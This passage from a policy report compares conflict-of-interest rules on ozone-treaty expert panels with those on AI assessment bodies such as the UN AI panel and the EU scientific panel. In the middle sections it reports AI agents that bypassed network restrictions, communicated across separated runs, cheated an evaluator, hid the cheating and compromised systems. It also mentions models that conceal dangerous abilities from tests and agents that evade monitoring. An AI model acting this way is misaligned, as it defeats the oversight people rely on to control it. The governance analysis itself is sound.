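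The estimators did not discount the advice enough. Earlier research on "anchoring" helps to explain why. People's guesses drift towards any number they have just seen, even one they know to be useless. In another experiment that Cain reports, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person trying to make them answer too high, and others read that the person wanted a low answer. The misleading figures strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

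In a repeat of the team's later experiment with house prices, disclosure again led advisers to give more biased advice, but it had little or no effect on how recipients used that advice. In the combined results of the original experiment and the repeat, disclosure left recipients financially worse off.

Other researchers have found that disclosure makes advice more honest under some conditions, and Cain and Banker (2020) review three examples in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when recipients could punish bad advice. Sah argues that a strong professional norm of putting clients first has a similar effect.

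Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, told advisers the true value to within a narrow range, and the feedback often revealed that an adviser had gone outside it. A doctor who recommends one reasonable treatment over another runs no such risk, and may not realise that a consulting contract has influenced the choice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is sound, and Church and Kuang conceded a version of it.

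Conditions on an ozone committee are somewhere between those in a laboratory and those in a doctor's surgery. If an engineer claims that no refrigerator can run on butane, colleagues who have built one can refute it. An engineer who predicts that converting a factory will take eight years instead of six can exaggerate far more easily, and the committee may have different members by the time anyone can check. Disclosure should therefore do more good for claims that a rival can test than for forecasts and cost estimates, which governments rely on to set deadlines.

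Committees also have advantages over the students in these experiments. The students had only a glimpse of each jar and one anonymous adviser's suggestion, whereas committee members are experts and hear several opinions. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. This suggests that disclosure and balance work best together, because readers can use the declaration to identify which claim to doubt and the other expert's figure to replace it.

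Disclosing an interest face to face can also make advice harder to reject. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt pressure to follow advice after the adviser had declared an interest, because rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide out of the adviser's sight. A committee that discusses a refrigerant with its patent holder in the room may face the same pressure. This is a reason to have the patent holder answer questions first and leave before the discussion, even if everyone trusts that person to stay silent.

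### Whom other bodies exclude

Excluding people with conflicts of interest avoids having to guess how far to discount their advice, but it can remove knowledge the committee needs. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded people whose investments in an affected company exceeded 100,000 dollars or 15 per cent of their wealth. It could grant waivers for smaller holdings. Congress later passed a law that effectively kept out members with financial conflicts. Cooper and Golec's working paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after the law.

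Such a loss occurred at an earlier meeting, where a committee considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest.

Lurie and colleagues nevertheless thought that committees with few or no conflicts were possible. Seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept declared conflicts to 20 per cent or less of appearances. But the rate ranged from 10 per cent for reproductive health to 51 per cent for anaesthetics. This range may mean that some committees could try harder, as the researchers believed, but it may equally mean that some fields have fewer experts without company ties. If so, a single limit for every committee would do the most damage in those fields.

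An expert excluded from a committee can still give it evidence. One FDA adviser had to step aside because he had invented a competing product. He then spoke in the public part of the same meeting and declared his interest, so his colleagues heard his evidence but he had no vote.

International bodies that exclude people with conflicts of interest usually allow exceptions. The climate panel, the IPCC, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, six years after employees of fluorochemical producers had helped to write its special report with TEAP. The policy lets a person with an unresolved conflict serve as an author only if their contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict. The Convention on Biological Diversity instead allows an exception if the group as a whole would otherwise lack the knowledge it needs.

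The climate and biodiversity bodies have to justify including an author with a conflict of interest, while under the ozone treaty a company engineer normally takes part fully. The difference makes sense because university scientists produce and publish most of the evidence on climate and biodiversity, so those bodies can usually replace an author who has a conflict. The ozone panels often can't replace a refrigerant engineer.

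The hardest comparison is with the UN's panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which governments agreed to create in 2022 and established in 2025. It covers the products of a large industry that also holds much of the data on them. Supporters of industry participation argue that the panel should involve the companies directly because it needs this data.

Schäffer and colleagues rejected that argument in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution* (2023). In their view, the panel can use companies' data without giving the companies a part in its work. They described tactics that industries have used to cast doubt on inconvenient evidence. They also proposed an independent auditor to check that participation followed the conflict rules and that the assessments represented the evidence fairly.

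The first ozone panel used the CFC producers' forecasts without admitting their employees, which supports this distinction between supplying data and taking part. The ozone rules also give nobody outside the panel the job of checking whether members' interests affected a report, a gap that an auditor who reads the text would fill.

Their argument is stronger for toxicity than for feasibility. A toxicologist can assess a laboratory study without having run it, provided the company hands over all the results. Whether a factory can change its process often depends on details that nobody has written down, and a committee may have to question an engineer at length to learn which details matter. The engineer could answer those questions as a witness or as a non-voting member.

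Company employees may withhold what their employer wants to keep secret, whether they sit on a panel or only give evidence to it. The ozone committees found this with the new car refrigerants and the stocks of methyl bromide. Schäffer and colleagues are right that a panel can get data from a company without offering it a seat, but the panel then needs another way to make the company hand over unfavourable results.

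## Company employees on today's AI assessment bodies

A chemical company can keep an unfavourable test result to itself, but once it sells the chemical, anyone can buy some and repeat the test. A frontier AI developer can also keep the product itself private, and its staff may work for months with a model that nobody outside the company has tried. A panel assessing the newest systems therefore depends even more on people whose employers have a stake in the findings.

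### What only the developers can see

In July 2026 the UN's new expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), described this dependence in a preliminary report, concluding that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025. Leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but they set the thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verified them. Government experts mainly received the test data that developers chose to share.

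Outsiders can question a released AI model, but they usually can't see its training data. If that data included the answers to a test, the model may have memorised them, and a high score would mean little. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and may hide a dangerous ability. One way to catch this is to train a classifier, a program that uses the model's internal activity to estimate, for example, whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, only the developer's staff and evaluators given access by the developer can do this.

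Incidents inside a company may be the hardest thing to learn about. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, bypassed network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

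This account comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, OpenAI would have been the only company with anything to disclose, and the panel would have depended on its willingness to publish.

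In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepted that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. It was most concerned, however, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Outsiders know little about this, while OpenAI's engineers would know best how often their agents had behaved this way before, and after which changes in training. The engineers would also have a reason to blame network security, because that is easier to fix than the way the company trains its models.

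### Forty members and their employers

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the job of the UN AI panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and can add briefs on particular subjects. Their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

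The resolution asks them to synthesise and analyse existing research. This makes company staff less useful than they were to the ozone treaty's first technology panel, which recruited engineers for results not yet published in journals. If a member from Google DeepMind described an unpublished test, they would probably break a duty to the company, and colleagues would have nothing to cite. The member could still warn that a published result was misleading or out of date, but the others might have to take the warning on trust.

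Anyone could apply to join the panel. According to its *FAQ*, the UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries in September and October 2025. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration". Governments therefore have less control over who joins than under the ozone treaty, where only a party can nominate someone to TEAP.

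No more than two of the panel's members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The affiliation limit stops one company from filling the panel with its staff, but it doesn't limit the total number of members from companies. The ozone rules don't limit how many members may share an employer.

The table sorts the members by the main employer or role given in the official list, *Panel Members*, as it stood in September 2026.

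| Main employer or role | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities | 26 |
| Large companies | 5 |
| Smaller companies that the member runs or co-founded | 2 |
| Public research bodies and programmes | 3 |
| Non-profit health organisation | 1 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| No current employer given | 2 |
| Total | 40 |

The five people from large companies are Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford. Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, and Román Orús is a co-founder and the chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing.

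As with the ozone committees, sorting people by employer understates the role of companies. Three of the university members, Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski, also helped found companies. Jian Wang, who directs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba Cloud. Of the 40 biographies, 11 mention a company that the member works for, runs or helped start, not counting the news site that Maria Ressa co-founded. The biographies don't show who still owns shares.

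Companies have a smaller presence on the AI assessment bodies than on the ozone committees. Their employees and founders hold seven of the 40 seats in the table, compared with 15 of 42 on the refrigeration committee and 11 of 19 on the fire committee.

Nobody on the list is from OpenAI or Anthropic, although the selection criteria would have allowed it. The members from other developers may not know much about training the newest models either. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation, and Abebe Tadesse runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and non-profits. Nickel, who leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, probably knows the most about it. The panel may therefore have accepted the appearance of a conflict of interest without gaining much of the knowledge that would justify it.

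Former employees could supply some of what is missing. Euronews (2026) linked the Assembly's vote on the members to recent departures from AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril", and Zoe Hitzig, who had left OpenAI, had expressed "deep reservations" about its strategy. People who leave over a disagreement can speak more freely than current staff. However, they may still own shares in their old employer or owe it confidentiality, and their knowledge will soon be out of date because the field changes so quickly.

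The company members balance one another better on some subjects than on others. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI, while Microsoft has invested heavily in it, so their employees had different interests when the panel examined OpenAI's incident. Krishna and Morgan's model suggests that this mixture of interests helps. But if the panel discusses whether every developer should open its models to outside testing, all these companies might prefer a cautious answer. The academics could object, but they would know less first-hand about what such access involves.

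### Disclosure that stays with the UN

The General Assembly requires candidates to disclose "all conflicts of interest" when they are nominated, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality or independence. Members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no procedure for recusal. The official list gives a short biography of each member and no declaration of interests.

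The panel says in its preliminary report that its members are also subject to the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), which cover many kinds of outside expert. Under these rules, an expert may not help manage a business or have a financial interest in it if the expert or the business could benefit from the expert's UN position. An expert in this situation must sell the interest or formally step aside from the matter.

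On paper, the UN rules are stricter than the ozone treaty's procedure, which lets co-chairs choose a mild restriction or none. Suppose a panel member owns shares in the AI company that employs them, and the panel is drafting a passage on whether outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models. The company could gain or lose from the wording, so under the UN rules the member would have to sell the shares or leave that passage to others.

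After selling the shares, the member would still draw a salary from the company, and the regulations don't make clear whether a salary counts as a financial interest. A non-binding official commentary says that part-time experts will usually have other jobs, which need only be compatible with their UN work. The rule on managing a business, taken literally, could require founders and executives such as Dramé and Orús to step aside from much of the report, since almost anything the panel writes about AI might help or harm their companies. The UN presumably applies the rule less literally.

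The Secretary-General decides whether a conflict exists, after consulting the body that appointed the expert. The Secretary-General can also ask for a financial statement, which stays confidential. This spares members from judging their colleagues, which ozone co-chairs must do. But the Secretary-General also recommended all 40 members, so finding a serious conflict could mean admitting that the selection had missed it. The regulations don't require the UN to tell the public when a member steps aside.

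Another clause bars experts from accepting payment from any government or private source for activities in the course of their UN duties, which fits poorly with a panel that includes company staff. If a company lets an employee work on the report during paid hours, a strict reader could call that a breach, though the UN may intend the clause to cover only extra payments and gifts. The ozone panels, by contrast, depend on companies letting their employees do panel work during paid hours.

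Governments left these gaps partly because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They instead adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should make its rules of procedure. The climate and biodiversity panels leave such rules, including conflict-of-interest policies, to a meeting of all their member states. Doing the same would give the UN AI panel clearer rules, but it would also let governments bargain over how the experts work.

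Members' ties to governments can also create conflicts of interest. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Neznamov, the panel's only Russian member, chairs his country's National AI Ethics Commission and works for Sberbank. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy for the Japanese government. Such experience is useful to a panel that advises governments, but members of the ozone treaty's panels might have to declare comparable roles publicly.

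### Three months to write the first report

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and had about three months to write their preliminary report. They met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. It doesn't identify who disagreed with what. The panel described the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which means much of the outside scrutiny was still to come.

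Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the panel on content and to the university on administration. Nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The arrangement gave unpaid or busy experts the help they needed, but whoever drafts a paragraph has some influence over it, even when the members approve the final wording.

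In December 2025 the United Nations University (2025) advised scientific panels to draw on insights from the private sector in ways that "preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest". What that means in practice depends on decisions about seats, votes and declarations of interest, which the General Assembly had mostly left open.

In its report, the panel said it could not have done its work without money or in-kind help from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. No AI company is on the list of donors, although the General Assembly had encouraged the private sector to contribute, as well as governments and foundations. The Assembly had also asked for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The panel named its donors but did not say how much each gave.

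### What critics of the panel found missing

Within days, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that readers could not see the members' interests, the amounts of the donations or any conditions attached to them, so the public had to trust the members as scientists without the information needed to check. The researchers did not claim that anyone had captured the panel.

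The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, while the climate panel keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour individual, itemised declarations because the AI panel itself warns about the concentration of power in a few AI companies. They also want a committee with rules on recusal, since publishing an interest doesn't show that anybody has dealt with it. This fits the experiments in which readers didn't discount biased advice enough after a disclosure.

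The critics' second objection is to the panel's evidence of AI progress. The panel warned that developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, but its claims about progress rely on benchmark scores and on an estimate that the length of certain software tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tucker and colleagues say much of this evidence comes from developers or organisations close to them, and that the panel should have explained how it corrected for that.

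The objection is fair, but it applies more to some figures than to others. The panel took the scores in its chart from Epoch AI, a research organisation, rather than directly from company announcements. On one test, FrontierMath, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Outsiders can check whether a released model gives the right answers, though they may not know whether it had seen similar problems in training. They would find it much harder to check a company's statement that an unreleased model is safe. Stating where each figure came from would help readers tell these cases apart.

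This problem would remain even if every company employee left the panel, because a professor who relies on a developer's test results can repeat the developer's errors without having a conflict of interest to declare.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. The emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. This would count as bias under the ozone rules. The UN panel does have members from other fields to offset it, including Ressa, a journalist, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. But readers can't tell how much influence these members had, because the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

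The critics wondered whether governments could filter the panel's findings. The panel has since said, in its September press release, that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues would still prefer a firmer separation, because the UN technology office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy mandate. They also suggest pooling donations so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report.

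The critics disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.

The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that this wording hides the people who design and train the systems, more than earlier OECD and EU definitions did. A company that wanted to avoid blame might like such a definition. But the panel also says that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes a passage attributing harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The wording may have come from an attempt to satisfy 40 people,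 and no public evidence connects it to the company members.

### Donors who also financed the developers

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, the British outlet Byline Times reported a less direct kind of interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

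A count of members by employer would miss such ties. Suppose a foundation funds a professor's research institute, and the foundation's founder also invests in an AI company. The professor has no job or shares at the company and may not know about the investment. Even the ozone rules don't require members to find out what else a funder owns. The UN resolution is broad enough to cover the grant if the grant could affect the professor's impartiality, but a reader would need the funder's name to trace the link to the AI company.

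It is also hard to say which way such a tie would push the panel. An investor in Anthropic might welcome severe findings about OpenAI. But the brief also raised doubts about how companies currently train AI agents, and investors in any frontier developer would dislike that. Some donors support AI risk research because they think the danger is serious, and they might like the brief for that reason. The UN's acknowledgement therefore strongly suggests that the panel needs public declarations, but it is weak evidence that money changed the brief.

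### Company staff as reviewers

Company staff are less involved in writing the *International AI Safety Report*, a series on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) credits more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

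Reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This let the writers hear from the two developers that have nobody on the UN AI panel without giving either a say in the conclusions. The first ozone panel heard from CFC producers in much the same way.

A company employee reviewing a draft can correct a mistake in it, but does not have to mention a failed test that the writers do not know about. Reviewers from rival companies may also object to the same sentence because it would be inconvenient for all of them. To judge the reviewers' influence, a reader would need to see their comments and the writers' replies.

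The report lists its contributors with their affiliations, including universities, think tanks and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Readers learn less from this list than from the ozone panels' declarations, because a university researcher with a company grant is listed only under the university's name.

The two reports are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN AI panel. His experience with the first report presumably helped the panel produce its own in three months. But if both reports reach the same conclusion about a risk, governments should not count it as two separate opinions.

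### Independence from every AI provider

The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps enforce its 2024 AI Act. Article 68 requires the panel's experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Each expert must also publicly declare their interests. The European Commission selects the experts, and its AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

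All five members of the UN AI panel who work for large companies would probably fail this test. Some other members might fail too, because a small firm or a public body can count as a provider under the Act. Leslie Teo, for example, works for AI Singapore, a public programme that develops an open language model. Whether the test would exclude him could depend on whether AI Singapore offers the model in Europe. The article does not specify how large a grant or consulting fee would end an academic's independence, so the Commission still has to make the kind of judgments that ozone co-chairs make.

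| | UN AI panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sit | Experts from any sector except UN staff; at most two per employer | Independent experts write; company staff review | Experts independent of all AI providers |
| What they disclose | All conflicts of interest, with no duty to publish them | Affiliations | A public declaration of interests |
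| Who decides on recusal | The Secretary-General judges conflicts; the member sells the interest or steps aside | Writers decide how to use reviewers' comments | The AI Office manages conflicts |
| Who pays | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | The UK AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat | The European Commission; member states may pay fees for advice |

The EU has more reason to be strict than the UN, because its panel's advice can have legal consequences. The experts can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a serious risk, and the Commission can then investigate the developer. An engineer employed by one developer could use such an alert to cause trouble for a competitor. The UN AI panel has no role in enforcement, so a biased sentence in one of its reports would do less immediate damage.

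The EU also has less need for company staff on its panel. If the panel shows that it needs information for its work, the Commission can require a developer to provide it and fine one that refuses. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint members of the panel to help. Neither the UN AI panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* has such powers. Both rely on published research and on what companies are willing to disclose.

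Even with these powers, the EU's experts have to know what to ask for. An engineer at the company would know that a training run had gone wrong and where to find the logs, but an outside expert might not know the run had happened. The Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The experts could still miss a worrying test result that never led to an incident.

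## Applying the ozone rules to AI assessment

The parties to the ozone treaty got inside knowledge by giving company engineers seats on its committees. They wrote the rules for those seats to suit a job somewhat different from that of AI panels.

### Choosing a replacement and judging a danger

The ozone engineers had to find replacements for chemicals that governments had already agreed to cut. AI panels are still trying to establish how dangerous the newest models are, and governments have not agreed on anything like a phase-out.

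An AI company's employee can therefore have more to lose by being honest. An engineer at Northern Telecom who reported that water cleaned circuit boards well was helping an employer that had already promised to give up CFC-113. An AI researcher who reports that a model can break into computer networks may quickly lose their employer its main product. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, a suspension that lasted 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues. The closest ozone precedent is methyl bromide. Many growers still meant to use it, and many governments lost confidence in the committee.

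Some AI questions are much closer to the ones TEAP answers. If governments required developers to monitor every AI agent working inside their own companies, a panel would need to know how much the monitoring cost, how much it slowed the agents and how soon a developer could have it running. The developers' engineers would know this best, and could explain it without judging how dangerous the agents were. A panel could seat them in a group on safeguards and keep them out of the group that assesses the danger.

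That division would be harder to maintain for AI than it was for ozone, because developers hold much of the evidence on how their newest models behave. The group assessing the danger would still have to question company staff, even if it gave them no vote.

Published proposals for AI bodies draw on many kinds of institution. The review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 of them and sorts them into seven models. For scientific advice, the climate panel is a common comparison, used by both Tucker and colleagues and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). A proposal for an expert commission on frontier AI also cites the ozone treaty's scientific panel. That panel is a sensible comparison for a body that judges danger, but the comparison leaves out TEAP, the panel that had to deal with company engineers. According to the same proposal,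 scientists have done little research on advanced AI for such a commission to assess.

### Who could contradict a developer?

Firms that bought CFC-113 could check the producers' claims about it by testing substitutes in their own factories. An AI panel would need people who can check a developer's claims with their own tests.

| Group | What its staff can check | Findings it might prefer | What it usually cannot see |
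|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | How released models fail in daily work | Ones that keep models cheap and available | Training and unreleased models |
| Security firms | How attackers use AI | Alarming ones, which help to sell defences | Developers' internal tests |
| Insurers | What accidents cost | Accurate ones, for risks they cover | Harms that have not yet led to claims |
| Rival developers | Whether a technical claim is plausible | Ones that hurt a competitor but spare the industry | The competitor's records |

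Business customers look most like the old user firms, but they would be a weak counterweight on questions of danger. A bank that uses a model to answer letters can measure how often the model makes mistakes, but can't easily find out whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The bank would suffer no more than anyone else if the model helped somebody attack a power grid. It also wants cheap access to better models, so it might well side with the developer against delaying a release. Northern Telecom could stop using CFC-113 by switching to water, but a bank that gives up one developer's model will probably buy another's.

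Research on biased advisers supports using advisers with opposing interests, and security firms' interests are opposed to developers'. Security firms also investigate real intrusions, so they have evidence that developers lack. But they may exaggerate, and a firm that builds products on a developer's model may be reluctant to criticise that developer. A panel would have to ask about both risks.

An insurer that pays for damage wants an accurate estimate of the risk. But it learns mostly from past claims, and there are none for disasters that haven't happened. It can also exclude risks it can't price, which leaves it little reason to study them.

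Rival developers know the most and would be good at finding flaws in each other's claims about safeguards, but they might all give the same answer on whether to allow outside testing of unreleased models. They disagree more about open models, which anyone can download. A finding that open models are dangerous would hurt the companies that release them and help those that don't, so a group assessing open models should hear from both.

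An AI panel would have few rival companies to draw engineers from. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement, in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chipmaker. If one company's engineer had a conflict of interest, the solvents committee could turn to another user firm, but on an AI panel every substitute might work for a company with the same stake.

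Secrets are also harder to protect when there are few developers. Suppose three developers each tell a panel how often their agents evade monitoring, and the panel publishes only the average. Each developer can multiply the average by three and subtract its own figure to learn the sum of the other two. With two developers, each could learn the other's figure.

Smaller developers could be useful on questions of cost, because they may struggle to pay for a safeguard that a large company can easily afford. The large company may also not mind a rule that keeps competitors out. Smaller developers already have complaints about access. In August 2026, large developers met US officials to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy about the framework's secrecy.

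### Sitting as an individual

Under the ozone rules, panel members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions from their employers. An AI company's researcher could make the same promise, but might have signed a contract that lets the company review anything they say in public about their work. The panel should therefore also get a written promise from the employer not to instruct the researcher, read drafts or punish an unwelcome conclusion. The employer would still decide on promotions, and many researchers sincerely share their company's view of the risks. The promise would not remove these influences, but the researcher could show it to a manager who tried to interfere.

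The rules on balance need more adaptation. The ozone committees look for expertise in the different alternatives to a chemical, such as ammonia and HFOs. An AI panel might look for people who favour different safeguards, or who disagree about whether today's training methods can produce a safe model. No group of 40 people could be balanced on every such question, so it would be better to balance the small group that writes each chapter.

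Under the ozone rules, TEAP can set up a temporary body for a specific request, normally for no more than a year. The body's report must explain how TEAP chose the body's members, according to the Ozone Secretariat. An AI panel could ask every chapter group for the same explanation. It could also use temporary groups to work faster, for example by bringing in two company engineers for a two-month study of one safeguard without giving them long-term seats.

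But somebody has to decide which views the group should include. If most of the evidence supports one side, a group with equal numbers from each side would make the question look more open than it is. The organisers could also choose a weak opponent on purpose. Publishing the reasons for their choices would let outsiders object, though perhaps too late to change the chapter.

TEAP's narrow mandate is easier to copy, and the UN AI panel already has to avoid prescribing policy. A company researcher could explain that a safeguard takes three months to build, but not argue that governments should allow a year. The panel would need to be stricter about words such as "safe" and "acceptable", which imply a judgment about how much risk people should tolerate. It could instead report that a model completed a simulated attack in 14 of 200 attempts, and let governments decide whether that was too many.

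A narrow mandate could also protect developers from awkward questions. A panel that may discuss only how to make a new model safer cannot ask whether the company should train it at all. The panel therefore needs freedom to choose some of its topics, as TEAP has in its annual progress report.

### Shares, job offers and stepping aside

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, some of which may be unvested, meaning the employee receives them only after staying for a set time. The ozone disclosure list doesn't mention unvested shares. An AI panel should use its form to ask members about them, and about any shares they kept after leaving another developer.

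An AI assessment body should also ask academics whether companies give them free computing or early access to models. A professor whose research depends on seeing a company's models before release has something to lose by annoying the company, even if it pays them nothing.

Members might reasonably object to publishing the details of their wealth. The panel could publish broad ranges, such as "more than one million dollars", and keep the exact figures private. Disclosure also made advice worse in some experiments, which is a harder problem. The panel should therefore use each declaration to decide what the member may work on.

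Job moves also need tighter rules. The ozone guidelines ignore jobs that a member has yet to apply for. That works tolerably well for an engineer who has spent decades in refrigeration, but in AI, a panel member from a university might assess a company's model in March and join the company in June. The panel could require members to report serious job talks with a company within a few days, instead of the 30 that the ozone rules allow, and to stop work on that company's models at once. It could also ask people who lead a chapter to wait six months before joining a company that the chapter assesses.

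A waiting period would be expensive for members, because a developer might pay a researcher more in six months than a university would in years. Some of the best candidates would refuse to lead a chapter. Applying the rule only to chapter leaders would drive away fewer candidates, though other members could still shape a report while hoping for a job with a developer.

Recusal would work best question by question, as it did on the old methyl bromide form. A Google DeepMind employee might have only an ordinary interest in a chapter on AI in schools, but a strong one in a comparison of Google's model with OpenAI's. A small outside committee should decide each case, because the member's colleagues may one day want a job at the same company. The committee could publish a line for each recusal, giving the topic and the kind of interest involved.

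On frontier models, however, this rule might exclude company staff from nearly every decision. An employee of any leading developer has a stake in how the panel describes the risks of advanced AI, how much testing it recommends and whether it trusts developers to police themselves. If the committee applied the rule honestly, the employee could sit on the panel but would rarely vote. It would be simpler to treat such people as witnesses from the start.

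### Secrets and dissent

The confidentiality clause in the ozone rules keeps members out of related work if they withhold information about their interests. In AI, this clause could exclude many of the most useful people, because researchers who understand the newest systems often work on unreleased ones. The ozone declarations suggest that members would more likely give only a job title and declare that they had withheld nothing.

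An AI panel could instead handle different kinds of secrets differently. If a developer wants to hide a training method from competitors, two or three members with no ties to other developers could read the evidence and tell the rest of the panel what they found. If criminals could learn from the published details how to attack a system, the panel could publish its conclusion without the attack method.

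National security is a harder problem. In May 2026, the US government made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models so that officials could understand the security implications before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The government may not want to share the results with an international panel whose members include Chinese and Russian citizens. If so, the panel could only report that it had asked for the evidence and not received it.

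Letting a few members see secret evidence would also require everyone else to trust them. A government that disliked the conclusion could say that nobody had checked it. The panel could reduce this problem by having two members write separate summaries before comparing notes, but readers outside the group would still have to trust them.

The panel should give more space to dissent than the ozone committees do, because it has less evidence to work with. Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI panel to define how much agreement counts as consensus, and to set out competing views and the basis for each.

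Voting would make it harder for a single member to get softer wording by holding out. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed voting by supermajority, and pointed out that the UN General Assembly requires two-thirds for its most important decisions. On a panel of 40, a two-thirds majority would be 27 votes, so 14 members could block a finding, and the five people from large companies would need nine others to join them to do so.

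A vote can't make weak evidence stronger, and members might trade support for each other's chapters. Naming dissenters is also a problem. Readers need to know a dissenter's interests to judge the dissent, but an employee who publicly contradicted their company might suffer for it. The panel could print "a member employed by a frontier developer" instead of a name, though with so few company members on the panel, colleagues might guess who it was.

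### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose that Ines, who tests models for safety at a frontier developer, joins an AI panel. Two years ago her employer granted her shares, now worth two million dollars in total, which she receives in equal parts over four years. She already owns half of them, and the other million dollars' worth has not yet vested.

The panel asks Ines to help assess whether AI models can hide dangerous abilities from safety tests. She knows that her employer's next model did so in an internal test last month. The company has not announced the model, and her contract forbids her to discuss it.

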